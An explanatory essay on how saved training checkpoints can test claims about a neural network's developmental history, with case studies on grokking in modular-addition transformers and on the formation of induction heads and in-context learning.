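# Saved training checkpoints as a test of what final weights suggest about a model's past

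## Checkpoints, final weights and claims about the past

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets the weights through many small updates, called steps. The weights start out random. At each step, the network makes predictions on a batch of examples, and an algorithm adjusts every weight slightly in a direction that should improve the predictions. A training run is one complete training of one model, with its own random seed and data order. A large language model, which learns to predict the next piece of text, usually goes through a hundred thousand steps or more.

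Researchers who want to know how a network works mostly study its final weights. They often also draw conclusions about how the network developed during training, for example that a certain mechanism formed early. Such a conclusion is a retrodiction, a claim about the past inferred from a later state. For some networks, researchers can check these claims against checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that the developers saved at known points in training.

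The final weights cannot settle most of these claims alone, and the reason is simple arithmetic. If w₀ stands for the starting weights and Δₜ for the update at step t, the weights after T steps are

w_T = w₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_T

A weight's final value does not show the sizes or order of the updates that produced it. A weight that ends at 0.8 may have risen gradually to that value, or it may have jumped to 3 and come back down. Some training histories do leave traces in the final weights, so an inference about a model's past can be a good guess, but it remains a guess until someone checks it.

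### What a checkpoint contains

EleutherAI, a research organisation that publishes open language models, has released unusually complete checkpoints for its Pythia models. According to EleutherAI's *Pythia-1B GPT-NeoX Checkpoints*, the folder for each saved step holds the weights, the training configuration and the state of the optimiser, the algorithm that computes the weight updates. Pythia's optimiser, Adam, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the recent gradients (the slopes used to decide which way to adjust the weight) and one of their squares. These averages aren't needed to run the model, but they are needed to restart training at step 20,000, for example, and have it continue as it originally did. They also make the files at least three times as large as the weights alone. In an older readme file, EleutherAI said it did not serve the full files at scale because of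 that size and low expected demand.

A checkpoint does not contain the text the model had read by then, the separate updates since the previous save, or labels for what each component is for. Occasionally the training step at which it was saved is missing too. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026), which traces how reasoning models came to write "wait", used a series of checkpoints from a model called OLMo-3 and found no documented step for the last one. The paper therefore treats that checkpoint as the end of the series without placing it on the time axis.

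Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce a number called the loss. For a language model, the loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token (word piece) that came next. The loss is 0.69 for a token given a probability of 1 in 2, and 4.6 for one given 1 in 100. Nearly all current language models are transformers, stacks of layers in which attention heads copy information between positions in the text. The smallest Pythia model has 48 heads and the largest has 1,440. A circuit is a set of components that together carry out an identified computation. Researchers test whether the model's output depends on a component by ablating (disabling) it, for instance by replacing the component's output with zeros or with its average, and measuring how much worse the model gets.

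### Five kinds of claim about the past

Suppose someone finds an attention head in a finished language model that attends from each closing bracket to the bracket that opened it, and that ablating this head makes the model bad at closing brackets. This finding describes the model as it is now. Someone might base at least five claims about the model's past on it, and each would need different evidence.

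The simplest claim about a model's past is a date, such as that an attention head began matching brackets around step 5,000. Measuring the head's bracket matching at every checkpoint will confirm or refute this to within the gap between two saves. A claim about order, such as that the head formed before the model could close brackets reliably, requires measuring both the head and the ability on the same run. If both change between the same two consecutive checkpoints, we can't tell from the checkpoints which came first.

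The head may also not be the original. Another head may have done the matching at step 5,000, and this one may have taken over at step 60,000. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes cases in which the components that carry an algorithm change while the algorithm persists. Someone who follows only the final head back through the checkpoints will then mistake the date of the takeover for the date the mechanism first appeared. To avoid that, one has to search all the heads at each checkpoint.

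It is harder to establish that an early structure was needed for a later one, for instance that the model could not have learned to match brackets without first having a head that attends to the previous token. Checkpoints can refute such a claim if the supposedly dependent structure appears first, but they can't prove it, because one structure can precede another without being needed for it. To establish the claim, someone has to block the early structure during training and see whether the later one still appears.

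Finally, the model may once have used a different solution. It might at first have closed brackets after a typical number of words, then stopped when it learned a better method. A finished model is less informative about this claim than about the other four, because the old solution may have left no trace.

### A fair test

Checkpoints are easy to misuse because, with 154 of them and a thousand heads, some curve will nearly always bend where a hypothesis predicts. A test that guards against this goes roughly as follows.

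1. State the claim before looking at the earlier checkpoints. *Inherited, Not Invented* is a recent example of doing this formally: its appendix lists predictions that its authors registered in advance, next to the outcomes.
2. Choose a measure. Researchers usually derive it from the mechanism in the finished model and then apply it backwards, as Barez and colleagues note, and such a measure can miss an earlier solution that worked in another way. It should also move smoothly. If a model gets each token of a ten-token answer right with probability 0.5, it gets the whole answer right about once in a thousand tries; at 0.9 per token it succeeds about 35% of the time. Scoring only whole answers turns steady progress into an apparent leap.
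3. Say what result would refute the claim. For the bracket head, this could be a checkpoint at which the model closes brackets well and the head does nothing of interest.
4. Apply the measure to the earlier checkpoints, including step 0, when the weights are still random. A pattern that is already there at step 0 did not come from training.
5. If the claim is causal, intervene. Ablating a head in the final model tells us that the model depends on it now. It does not tell us that the ability arose because the head formed. For that, researchers can use a forked run: they restart training from a saved checkpoint with one thing changed and compare the outcome with that of an unchanged continuation.

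The comparison with step 0 has caught mistakes. In *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out that two popular ways of interpreting networks give plausible-looking results even on untrained networks: sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into simpler features, and saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered.

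The same paper presents a study of memorisation as an example of good practice. The builders of Pythia guessed in advance that a language model would be more likely to memorise text that appeared late in training. Their first experiments found no effect of position, but later studies with refined methods found that the guess was right. Biderman, Khan and colleagues credit the researchers because the null result led to better methods. I think a sceptic could fairly reply that stating a hypothesis early is only part of the protection, because a hypothesis is easier to confirm if a failed test can be replaced than if the measure is fixed from the start.

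### The argument for looking at training

Naomi Saphra, then a postdoctoral researcher at New York University, made the general case in *Interpretability Creationism*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient. The title is her name for methods that look only at a model's final state and ignore how it developed. She argues that such methods produce pleasing stories that nobody can tell apart from useful analysis. A structure in a finished network might serve an important function, but it might also be a leftover from early training or a side effect that never did anything. Neurons that respond to a single class of image, for example, turned out to be left over from early training. Saphra borrows these possibilities from evolutionary biology.

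Ablation gives some evidence of which structures in a network are important and which are idle, but Saphra argues that it has two limits. An intervention usually tests only one narrow type of behaviour, and it puts the network in a condition it never met in training, where it may behave erratically for reasons that have little to do with the ablated structure. In a 2025 interview, Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, she gave the example of a neuron that ruins a model's French when switched off, which may happen only because the neuron interacts strongly with everything else. These limits weaken the evidence from ablation, whether the checkpoint is old or new. Checkpoints add a separate line of evidence, because a structure that is responsible for an ability should arise at about the same time as that ability.

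The essay's best example comes from her own work. Her co-authors had trained text classifiers many times with different random seeds and found that the finished models fell into clusters that generalised to new examples in different ways. They suspected that the runs had become trapped in separate basins, regions of low loss with higher loss between them. But the finished models were equally consistent with one cluster being made up of slow runs that would have joined the other given more time. So the team looked at several checkpoints. Models near the centre of either cluster became more tightly connected to it as training went on, as expected if they were trapped, while some other models moved to the better cluster. The suspicion was therefore right for some of the runs, but the team could not have identified which ones from the final weights alone.

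Saphra concedes that some claims can be settled by examining only the finished network, such as that a neuron is active when the input has some property, or that a certain kind of information is still accessible inside the model. She also concedes that causal claims need interventions, even when they are based on watching training. She proposes only that anyone who analyses a trained model should run the same analysis on a few earlier checkpoints. She thinks this takes very little extra work, which is true where the checkpoints exist.

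Biderman, Khan and colleagues ask for much more in their 2026 position paper. They argue that a model is a snapshot of a process, and that a science of AI should explain why a model developed a behaviour as well as why it gave a particular answer. They would judge progress by whether researchers can first predict the outcome of training, then redirect a run that is going wrong, and eventually design training that reliably produces the properties they want. Saphra is one of the paper's six authors, so it is not an independent second opinion.

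The paper answers four opposing views. The first, held by some engineers, is that experiments, benchmarks and later fixes are enough as long as systems keep improving. The paper replies that these methods work but give little warning of failures and little guidance about the next scale up. The second and third views are that networks are too complex for theory and that training is too random for it. The paper answers both well by pointing out that researchers already predict a model's loss from its size and computing budget, and that genetics and thermodynamics use statistics to handle randomness. The fourth view is that AI systems should do the research, whether or not people can follow it. The paper objects that this confuses optimisation with understanding. That seems right about research that nobody can read, though an automated researcher could also run checkpoint tests and report them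 in plain terms.

The last objection, from people who work on safety, is that reducing harm now by adjusting finished models cannot wait for a theory. Biderman, Khan and colleagues grant that such measures are often necessary and offer their science as a supplement. How much it would add is still unclear. Barez and colleagues know of no published system that monitors a large training run, intervenes when a measure leaves its range and then checks the result. Testing a retrodiction requires only a precise claim and the saved weights, which is far less than this programme needs.

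### Which checkpoints are public

The standard collection of checkpoints is *Pythia*, for which Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They trained each size once on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and once on a version with near-duplicates removed. Models trained on the same version received the same data in the same order. Each model has 154 checkpoints: step 0, then steps 1, 2, 4 and so on, doubling up to 512, then every 1,000 steps from 1,000 to 143,000. Each step covers 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens, and a whole run covers just under 300 billion. The team also published a tool that reconstructs the exact batch used at each step, so researchers can find out what data a model had been trained on by any checkpoint.

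Earlier collections had far fewer checkpoints than Pythia. The Pythia team counted 30 for GPT-Neo, 8 for BLOOM and 2 for OPT, using the model with the fewest checkpoints in each family. Pythia's first release had no checkpoints before step 1,000. EleutherAI's *Pythia-70M* records that the organisation added them when it retrained the models. *PolyPythias* (2025) adds 45 training runs, which brings the total to ten random seeds at each of five model sizes, so researchers can check whether an event results from the training recipe or is particular to one run. Pythia's training used 16-bit numbers and had a known precision problem, so *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) ran the checkpoints at 32-bit precision.

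Pythia's models are small and old by the standards of late 2026. The main newer series is OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) describes the first stage of training for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model as running from step 0 to step 1,907,359, or four trillion tokens. That is more than 13 times as much text as a Pythia model was trained on. Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, by one of the model's makers, lists intermediate checkpoints, data and training logs for models of 7 and 32 billion parameters. Researchers tend to combine series. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) tested whether abilities emerge in the same order across OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Pythia, Amber and Crystal. The last two are 7-billion-parameter models from the LLM360 project.

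Checkpoints of much larger models may follow. In September 2026 a university in Abu Dhabi, MBZUAI (2026), announced K2 Horizon, six open models of 0.9 to 375 billion parameters from its Institute of Foundation Models (IFM). According to IFM's *K2 Horizon 7B GGUF*, the intermediate checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter model have been released. In early September, IFM's *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8* offered only the final checkpoint of the largest model, and IFM promised to release the others later.

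Other recent releases provide more widely spaced checkpoints. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) provides checkpoints from each major stage of training, and *Apertus 1.5* (2026) offers major intermediate checkpoints plus one for each stage of post-training, the tuning that follows the main training. Stage checkpoints can show that a mechanism arose during the main training and survived the tuning, but they give little information about when it arose.

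Saphra told Quanta Magazine that companies that give outsiders some access to a model's internals rarely include intermediate checkpoints, and that access to more than one training run of a large model is even rarer. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) audited the documentation of 41 releases with public weights. It examined what a researcher would need to connect a checkpoint with its training, but did not score checkpoints themselves. None of the 27 releases it classed as open only in their weights gave access to the training code or met the audit's standard for replicable data.

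## Grokking in modular addition

In grokking, a network first fits all its training examples while still failing on unseen ones, and only much later, often abruptly, starts to get the unseen ones right. Alethea Power and colleagues first reported it in small transformers trained on arithmetic. Test accuracy, the share of unseen examples answered correctly, stays low for thousands of steps and then jumps, so a natural guess is that the general solution formed at that point. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested this guess in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They worked out how a finished network did its arithmetic, then measured how much of this mechanism was already present at earlier points in training.

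### The task and the algorithm

The task was to add two whole numbers between 0 and 112 and give the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. Nanda and colleagues trained on 30% of them, about 3,830, and tested on the rest. Their network was a one-layer transformer with four attention heads followed by 512 neurons. For each pair it produced 113 scores, called logits, one for each possible answer. Each update used the whole training set, so one step was one epoch (a full pass through the training data). They also used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each step. The network soon got every training pair right, but its test accuracy rose to nearly 100% only after around 10,000 epochs.

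The finished network adds numbers by rotation, as on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is a turn of 30°. Adding 9 and 7 means turning 270° and then another 210°, for a total of 480°. That is a full circle plus 120°, the position of 4, which is the remainder when 16 is divided by 12. No division is needed because a full circle returns to the same position. The method also works if each hour is a turn of 150°. Then 9 is at 270° and 7 is at 330°, and their sum is equivalent to 240°, which is again the position of 4.

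The network represented angles numerically, using their sines and cosines. For 113 numbers, let w = 2πk/113, where the frequency k is the number of full turns the angle makes as the input runs through all 113 values. The algorithm has three steps.

1. The embedding, a table that turns each input into a list of numbers, converts a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b.
2. The attention heads and neurons combine these to get the cosine and sine of the summed angle, using cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and the matching formula for the sine.
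3. For each candidate answer c, the output layer computes cos(w(a+b−c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

In the clock example, the correct answer 4 scores cos 360° = 1, its neighbour 5 scores 0.87, and 10, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

One frequency isn't enough to pick out the right answer from 113 numbers, because some wrong answers score almost as well. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 gets a score of 0.998. At frequency 35, the same answer gets −0.990, so adding the two scores rules it out. The main network used five key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

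The evidence for this algorithm in the final weights is unusually good. A weighted sum of the five cosines explains 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Removing any one key frequency from the scores raised the loss sharply, while keeping only the key frequencies lowered it by 70%. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the neuron activity outside the ten directions the algorithm uses (a sine and a cosine for each frequency), the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that would result from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

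### Measuring the finished mechanism in earlier checkpoints

None of this shows when the algorithm arose. To find out, Nanda and colleagues turned their ablations into two progress measures, which track a mechanism's formation during training. To compute each measure, they first split the network's scores over all the input pairs into waves of different frequencies.

Restricted loss is the loss after deleting everything except a constant and the waves that the algorithm produces at the five key frequencies. It is low if the algorithm can do the task by itself.

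Nanda and colleagues measured excluded loss, which is the loss after deleting only the key frequencies, on the training pairs. The deletion should raise the loss sharply if the network relies on the algorithm, but hardly at all if it has only memorised the training pairs, because memorised answers are spread across all frequencies.

They applied both measures to the run from its start, and training fell into three phases.

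| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | falls | stays high | stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | rises | starts to fall | stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

The dates mark bends in curves, so they are approximate.

If the algorithm had instead arisen at the jump, deleting the key frequencies from a checkpoint at epoch 5,000 would not have hurt the network's performance on its training pairs, and keeping only those frequencies would have given useless answers. Both measures would have stayed the same until about epoch 9,400 and then changed together with the test loss. Beren Millidge had proposed something like this, with training moving at random among solutions that all fit the training data until it finds one that generalises.

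Excluded loss began to rise about 8,000 epochs before the jump. For most of the flat stretch, the network was relying more and more on the key frequencies for answers it had already memorised. It still failed the test pairs because the memorised part of the mechanism added noise to its scores on them. Deleting this noise by hand improved accuracy on unseen pairs well before the intact network's accuracy improved. The behaviour changed suddenly because weight decay removed the memorised solution during cleanup.

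The same phases appeared in four more runs with other random seeds. Memorisation was over by about epoch 1,400 in all five runs, but the later phases came at different times. The paper acknowledges that the measures follow the approach to the jump but can't predict when it will come.

To test whether weight decay caused the circuit to form, Nanda and colleagues trained networks without it. These networks never grokked, and their excluded loss never rose, which suggests that the circuit did not form. Some runs did grok when weight decay was replaced with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, but none did with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights.

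### Other group operations

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into a third. The 120 ways of reordering five objects form another group, where combining two reorderings means doing one after the other. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks on seven groups and found the same general method in all of them. The networks turned the two input elements into matrices, multiplied them, and compared the product with the matrix for each candidate answer. In modular addition the matrices are rotations, so the Fourier algorithm is a special case of this method.

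For the reorderings of five objects, restricted and excluded loss again showed phases of memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup, which overlapped somewhat. This replication used new tasks, but two of its three authors had also worked on the first paper.

The details varied much more than the method did. A group usually has several sets of matrices that the method could use, called representations, and the five-object group has six useful ones. In the main run, the network learned the simplest representation at about epoch 250 and a richer one at about epoch 50,000. The simplest records only whether a reordering takes an even or an odd number of swaps. Across 50 random seeds, the networks learned different numbers and combinations of representations, and even networks that ended with the same set could learn them in a different order. Some runs grokked twice, as they learned separate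 representations at different times. Knowing the method is therefore not enough to reconstruct the order of events in a particular run, even with the history of another run that differs only in its random seed.

### Competing circuits

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, proposed a testable explanation of why a network abandons an answer it has already memorised. Once a network gets every training example right, it can still reduce its loss by making the correct scores larger, which usually takes larger weights. Weight decay, however, penalises large weights. Training therefore strengthens whichever circuit produces the largest scores from the smallest weights, a property that Varma and colleagues call efficiency. Grokking happens if the generalising circuit is more efficient than the memorising one but slower to learn. In a toy simulation,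 the test loss fell late when both conditions held, immediately when the two circuits learned at the same speed, and never when the generalising circuit was the less efficient one.

A memorising circuit should become less efficient as the training data grow, because it needs more weight to store each added example, while a circuit that adds needs no change. To check this, Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random answers, which can only be memorised, and others on so much data that nearly all of their output came from the adding circuit. The weight needed for a score of a given size grew with the data in the networks trained on random answers and stayed constant in the others. The two circuits should therefore be equally efficient at some critical dataset size.

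The theory implies that grokking should be reversible. If a network that has grokked continues training on a subset smaller than the critical size, memorising becomes the more efficient solution and test accuracy should collapse. Varma and colleagues called this ungrokking and confirmed that it happens. Test accuracy after the further training fell from high to near zero within a narrow range of subset sizes, and changing the strength of the weight decay had almost no effect on where the drop occurred, as the theory had predicted. The result held on many other tasks.

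Ungrokking is strong support for the theory, because the theory required it and few people would otherwise have expected the sharp threshold. It also makes a network's past harder to infer from its final performance, because an ungrokked network fits its training data and fails on nearly everything else, like a network that never generalised. Its checkpoints, however, would show a period of perfect test accuracy.

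The evidence from semi-grokking, a late rise to only middling test accuracy, is weaker. Near the critical dataset size, the theory allowed a network to end up with either a mixture of the two circuits or just one of them. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on datasets of 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, and at least 6 clearly ended up semi-grokked. They guess that many of the semi-grokked networks would have generalised fully with more training.

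The main weakness of the account is that it relies on weight decay, while grokking can also happen without it. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) gives simple examples in a two-layer network. It proposes that the network first fits the training data with its random initial features almost unchanged, and only later adapts those features to the task. Varma and colleagues speculate in reply that ordinary gradient descent may itself have a slight bias towards efficient circuits, which adds to the effect of weight decay. That would fit with grokking slowing down as weight decay gets weaker.

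The two accounts may be compatible. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) suggests that existing explanations often describe different aspects of one process. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) warns that the delay can have different causes even when the learning curves are similar, so the curves alone aren't enough to choose between explanations.

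In *Beyond Progress Measures*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) criticise existing progress measures more directly. They argue that these measures detect an even spacing of the number embeddings caused by weight decay, which isn't sufficient for grokking because the choice of training pairs limits test accuracy. They propose a measure that is much simpler to compute, the average distance between the embeddings of neighbouring numbers, which changes almost exactly when the test loss does. That close agreement is a drawback for dating the mechanism, since excluded loss was informative because it changed thousands of epochs before the test loss.

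### Could the network have used another algorithm first?

Restricted and excluded loss both start from the final network's frequencies, so they share the weakness of backward tracking, which follows only the final model's components. They could miss frequencies that the network used for a while and then dropped. Nanda and colleagues describe a version of excluded loss that guards against this. At each point in training, they delete each of the 56 distinct frequencies in turn and take the largest resulting loss. The curves were broadly similar to the originals, so these runs show no sign of an earlier set of frequencies. Both versions could still miss an early solution that didn't use waves.

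Chughtai and colleagues found that some of their smaller networks, after generalising, replaced the even-or-odd representation with a richer one late in training. A progress measure built from the final state of such a network would miss the earlier representation. The researchers could see it because they tracked every representation of the group throughout training.

Networks can learn more than one algorithm for modular addition. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks to add modulo 59 and found a second algorithm, most clearly in a transformer whose attention they had held constant. It places the numbers on a circle, as the clock method does, but then takes the midpoint between the two inputs. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to find which slice of the "pizza" contains the midpoint.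 If the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, the midpoint falls at the centre and doesn't identify the sum. The network's scores for possible answers therefore depend on how far apart the inputs are, unlike in the clock method. In the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores for each circle, and the clock formula about 75%.

An early Pizza stage on the same frequencies would probably also have lowered Nanda and colleagues' restricted loss, because Pizza scores contain the same cosines, multiplied by a factor that depends on the distance between the inputs. The three phases are therefore good evidence of when addition on circles arose, but weaker evidence that the network used its final algorithm from the start. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), Clock and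 Pizza networks both carry out the same, more abstract procedure, in which each group of neurons narrows the answer down to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and the overlap of those sets identifies the answer. At that level of description, a switch from Pizza to Clock would hardly count as a change of algorithm.

Zhong and colleagues also inferred part of their Pizza network's history from its final weights. The network contained three circles that reached 99.7% accuracy by themselves, and three more that reached only 16.7%. The weaker circles were well suited to handle the opposite pairs on which the main ones fail. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the weaker circles formed early to make up for this failure, and that weight decay later removed their influence but left them visible in the embedding. This is plausible, and checkpoints could test it. If the conjecture is right, ablating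 the weaker circles should hurt performance more early in training than at the end.

### The same circuit without the delay

The algorithm in a finished network does not reveal whether the network grokked. Nanda and colleagues varied the share of pairs they trained on and found that with 60% or more, the network generalised without a delay. These networks also learned the Fourier algorithm. The one trained on 70% of the pairs used frequencies 14, 15 and 26, and its cosines explained 99.0% of the variation in its scores. A network trained on 40%, which did grok, used four frequencies, and its cosines explained 94.9%. Only the training record shows that the network trained on 40% spent a long time failing on unseen pairs.

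Those two networks were trained on different amounts of data, so they aren't perfectly matched. Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking vs. Learning*, made a cleaner comparison by changing only the size of the random starting weights and keeping the data, architecture and weight decay fixed. Larger starting weights made the network overfit first and generalise late, while smaller ones let training and test accuracy rise together. They then measured how strongly each neuron concentrated on a single frequency, on a scale where about 0.5 means the neuron handles only the sine and cosine of one frequency. The averages were 0.43 for grokked networks and 0.53 for steadily trained ones, which they regard as comparable.

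The one difference they found was that some steadily trained networks were much more compressible than grokked ones, meaning that they stayed accurate after losing a larger share of their smallest weights. In this set-up, very high compressibility would suggest that a network had not grokked. But the extra compressibility disappeared when the batch size increased from 64 to 200, so its absence is only weak evidence that a network grokked.

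Knowing the training recipe may not be enough to tell whether a delay occurred, either. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), no model size tested with the primes 193, 197 and 199 produced a delay in every one of ten random seeds. *Towards Understanding Grokking* (2022) removed the delay by adjusting the training settings, and *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* describes an optimiser that largely removes it while still reaching strong final generalisation.

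Manning-Coe and colleagues also studied a task in which they found none of the hidden progress seen in modular addition. Their networks had to classify 16 × 16 grids of up and down arrows, a standard physics model of a magnet, as ordered or disordered. The finished networks relied on the grid's energy, which depends on how many neighbouring arrows disagree. During the flat stretch before test accuracy jumped, the networks' representation of energy did not improve, and the weights mostly just shrank uniformly. Better measures might still reveal some progress. So far, though, gradual formation behind a flat curve is a finding about modular addition and some related tasks, and it would be a mistake to assume it wherever an ability appears suddenly.

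### Matching checkpoints across runs

So far, each network's checkpoints have served to reconstruct that network's history. If we could match checkpoints from different runs by training stage, one well-documented run could serve as a timeline for others. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, tested whether such matching works in one-layer transformers that learned addition modulo 97.

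Truong defines two checkpoints as being in the same training state, relative to a given disturbance, if they respond alike when training is disturbed and then continues. The disturbance was a pulse of weight decay at three times the normal strength for 200 steps. Truong started two runs from each checkpoint with identical data order, one with the pulse and one without, and compared their test losses after 500 steps. Truong repeated this three times per checkpoint, with a fresh data order each time.

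The response turned out to be a stable property of a checkpoint. Across 114 checkpoints from 20 new runs, the reproducibility score was 0.934. It is calculated as

V_checkpoint / (V_checkpoint + V_repeat)

where V_checkpoint is the variance between checkpoints and V_repeat is the variance between repeats from the same checkpoint. A score of 1 would mean that repeats agreed perfectly. The score fell to 0.59 when the comparison came after 1,000 steps and to 0.53 after 2,000, as random differences between the continuations built up.

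Truong then asked whether the response could be predicted from the checkpoint alone, without further training. Fifteen descriptors summarised the checkpoint's weights, internal activity and optimiser state. Within a run, the descriptors' deviations from the run's average helped predict deviations in the response, beyond what the losses and the overall size of the weights could explain. Truong next tried to match each checkpoint with one from a different run that would respond in the same way. Adding the descriptors to the losses and weight size reduced the mismatch in response by 16.1%.

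Most of the apparent gain probably came from giving the matching procedure extra versions of information it already had. As a control, Truong made placebo descriptors by taking the part of each descriptor that the losses and weight size did not predict and shuffling it between runs. The placebos should have added no new information, yet their median gain was 12.9%, and 30% of them equalled or beat the real descriptors.

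The negative result doesn't rule out a weak correspondence between runs. Truong added an artificial signal and found that the test could reliably detect one about eight times as strong as the comparable signal in the real descriptors. The study also covers only one task, one architecture and one kind of disturbance, and the matching used some of the runs that had guided the choice of descriptors. Still, fifteen measurements of a checkpoint were not enough to place it reliably on another run's timeline, although the networks were small and all learned the same modular addition task.

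## Induction heads and the start of in-context learning

In-context learning means getting better at a task from information in the prompt, with no change to the weights. A model does this when it reads "sea: mer, bread: pain, milk:" and continues with "lait", or when it predicts the later words of a document better than the earlier ones. Researchers found attention heads in trained models that could account for some of this ability, which suggested that the ability began when those heads formed. Evidence from checkpoints largely supports this idea for copying from earlier text, but later training experiments have weakened the case for it in other kinds of in-context learning.

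### The two-part circuit

Suppose a story mentions "Mrs Dursley", and some lines later the model reaches "Mrs" again. If each word is one token, the text has the form A B … A, and the model could reasonably guess that B comes next. An induction circuit makes this guess using two attention heads in different layers.

1. A previous-token head in an earlier layer attends, at every position, to the token just before it and copies that token's identity forward. The position of B then also holds the information that A came before it.
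2. An induction head in a later layer searches, at the second A, for a position that holds the information "A came before". It finds B there and raises the score of B as the next token.

The rule works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred in training, so researchers test for it with a random sequence of tokens repeated twice. A head's prefix-matching score is the average share of its attention that goes to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence. The best head in each of the eight small models examined in *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) scored between 0.87 and 0.98, while a random head would score about 0.01.

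A different circuit can produce the same behaviour. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) found signs that in GPT-2 the earlier head looks up previous copies of the current token and passes their positions to the later head, which attends one token further along. A high prefix-matching score therefore shows what a head does, but not which other head it relies on.

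### What ablation in a finished model leaves open

*Reading Without a Reader* ablated, or switched off, the top-scoring induction head in each finished model and compared the damage to in-context copying with the damage from ablating 24 random heads. The effect was clear in OPT-125M and Pythia-160M, borderline in Pythia-410M, and weak or not significant in the GPT-2 family. Ablating the same layer's MLP, a block of ordinary neurons, had at least as large an effect. In Pythia-70M, it changed the copying score by 2.16, compared with 1.41 for the head.

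Even if the ablation had wiped out in-context copying completely, it would show only that the finished model depends on the head. As with the bracket-matching head, something else may have done the copying earlier in training. Another change, such as the model learning to pass information between layers, may have made both the head and other in-context abilities possible at the same time. A weak effect is ambiguous too, because other heads may make up for the missing one.

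### Checkpoints from 34 models

Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic studied how induction heads and in-context learning developed in 34 transformers, with one training run each. The small models had one to six layers, and some had only attention heads while others also had MLPs. They trained for 10,000 steps, or about 10 billion tokens, and the team saved a checkpoint every 50 steps, for 200 per model. The six full-scale models had between 13 million and 13 billion parameters. The team saved these at step numbers that doubled each time, which gave only 14 or 15 checkpoints per model.

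The team measured in-context learning as

gain = (loss on the 50th token) − (loss on the 500th token),

averaged over many texts. In models with more than one layer, the gain was below 0.15 early on, rose abruptly to about 0.4, and then stayed there. A gain of 0.4 means that the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, taking a geometric average. The rise happened between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, which for the large models was 1–2% of the way through training. In the small models, the paper puts it at about 1 to 3 billion.

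The final gain was about the same in a two-layer model as in the one with 13 billion parameters. The larger model predicted better at every position, but most of its advantage appeared within the first ten tokens of a text.

Prefix-matching scores rose sharply in the same window. The loss curve also had a visible bump there, where the loss briefly improved faster. This was the only part of training where the curve did not flatten steadily. One-layer models showed none of these changes. Olsson and colleagues called the event a phase change and proposed that induction heads might be the mechanism behind most in-context learning in transformers of any size.

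The team compared the models' predictions token by token on the first paragraph of Harry Potter. During the phase change, the models became much better at completing "Dursleys" where the name recurs. They became worse at predicting "Potter" the first time "Mrs Potter" appears, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. This new mistake is good evidence for copying, since a general improvement in language skill would not have caused it.

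### Coincidence and cause

The timing evidence is much better for the small models than for the large ones. Most of the full-scale models had checkpoints at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so only one fell inside the phase-change window. Any two changes between 2.1 and 4.3 billion tokens would look simultaneous. The small models had about 40 checkpoints between 1 and 3 billion tokens. Their window overlapped with the warm-up, the first 1.5 billion tokens of training, when the size of the updates was still increasing. But the one-layer models had the same warm-up and no phase change, so the warm-up alone can't explain the phase change.

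To go beyond timing, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture. An attention head finds relevant positions by comparing a query from the current position with a key at each earlier one. In the modified "smeared key" models, each head could mix the key of a token with the key of the token before it:

new kⱼ = s·kⱼ + (1 − s)·kⱼ₋₁

Here kⱼ is the key at position j, and s is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. The mixed key already contains information about the preceding token, so an induction head can form in a single layer, without a previous-token head. If induction heads cause the gain, one-layer models should now show it, and they did. Two-layer models went through the phase change earlier than unmodified ones. The paper states that larger models also changed earlier, but presents results only for one and two layers.

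This is evidence that induction heads cause the gain in in-context learning, because the researchers changed when the heads formed and the timing of the gain shifted too. The evidence is incomplete because the modification also helps any other mechanism that benefits from knowing the preceding token, so it can't fully separate induction heads from any related mechanisms.

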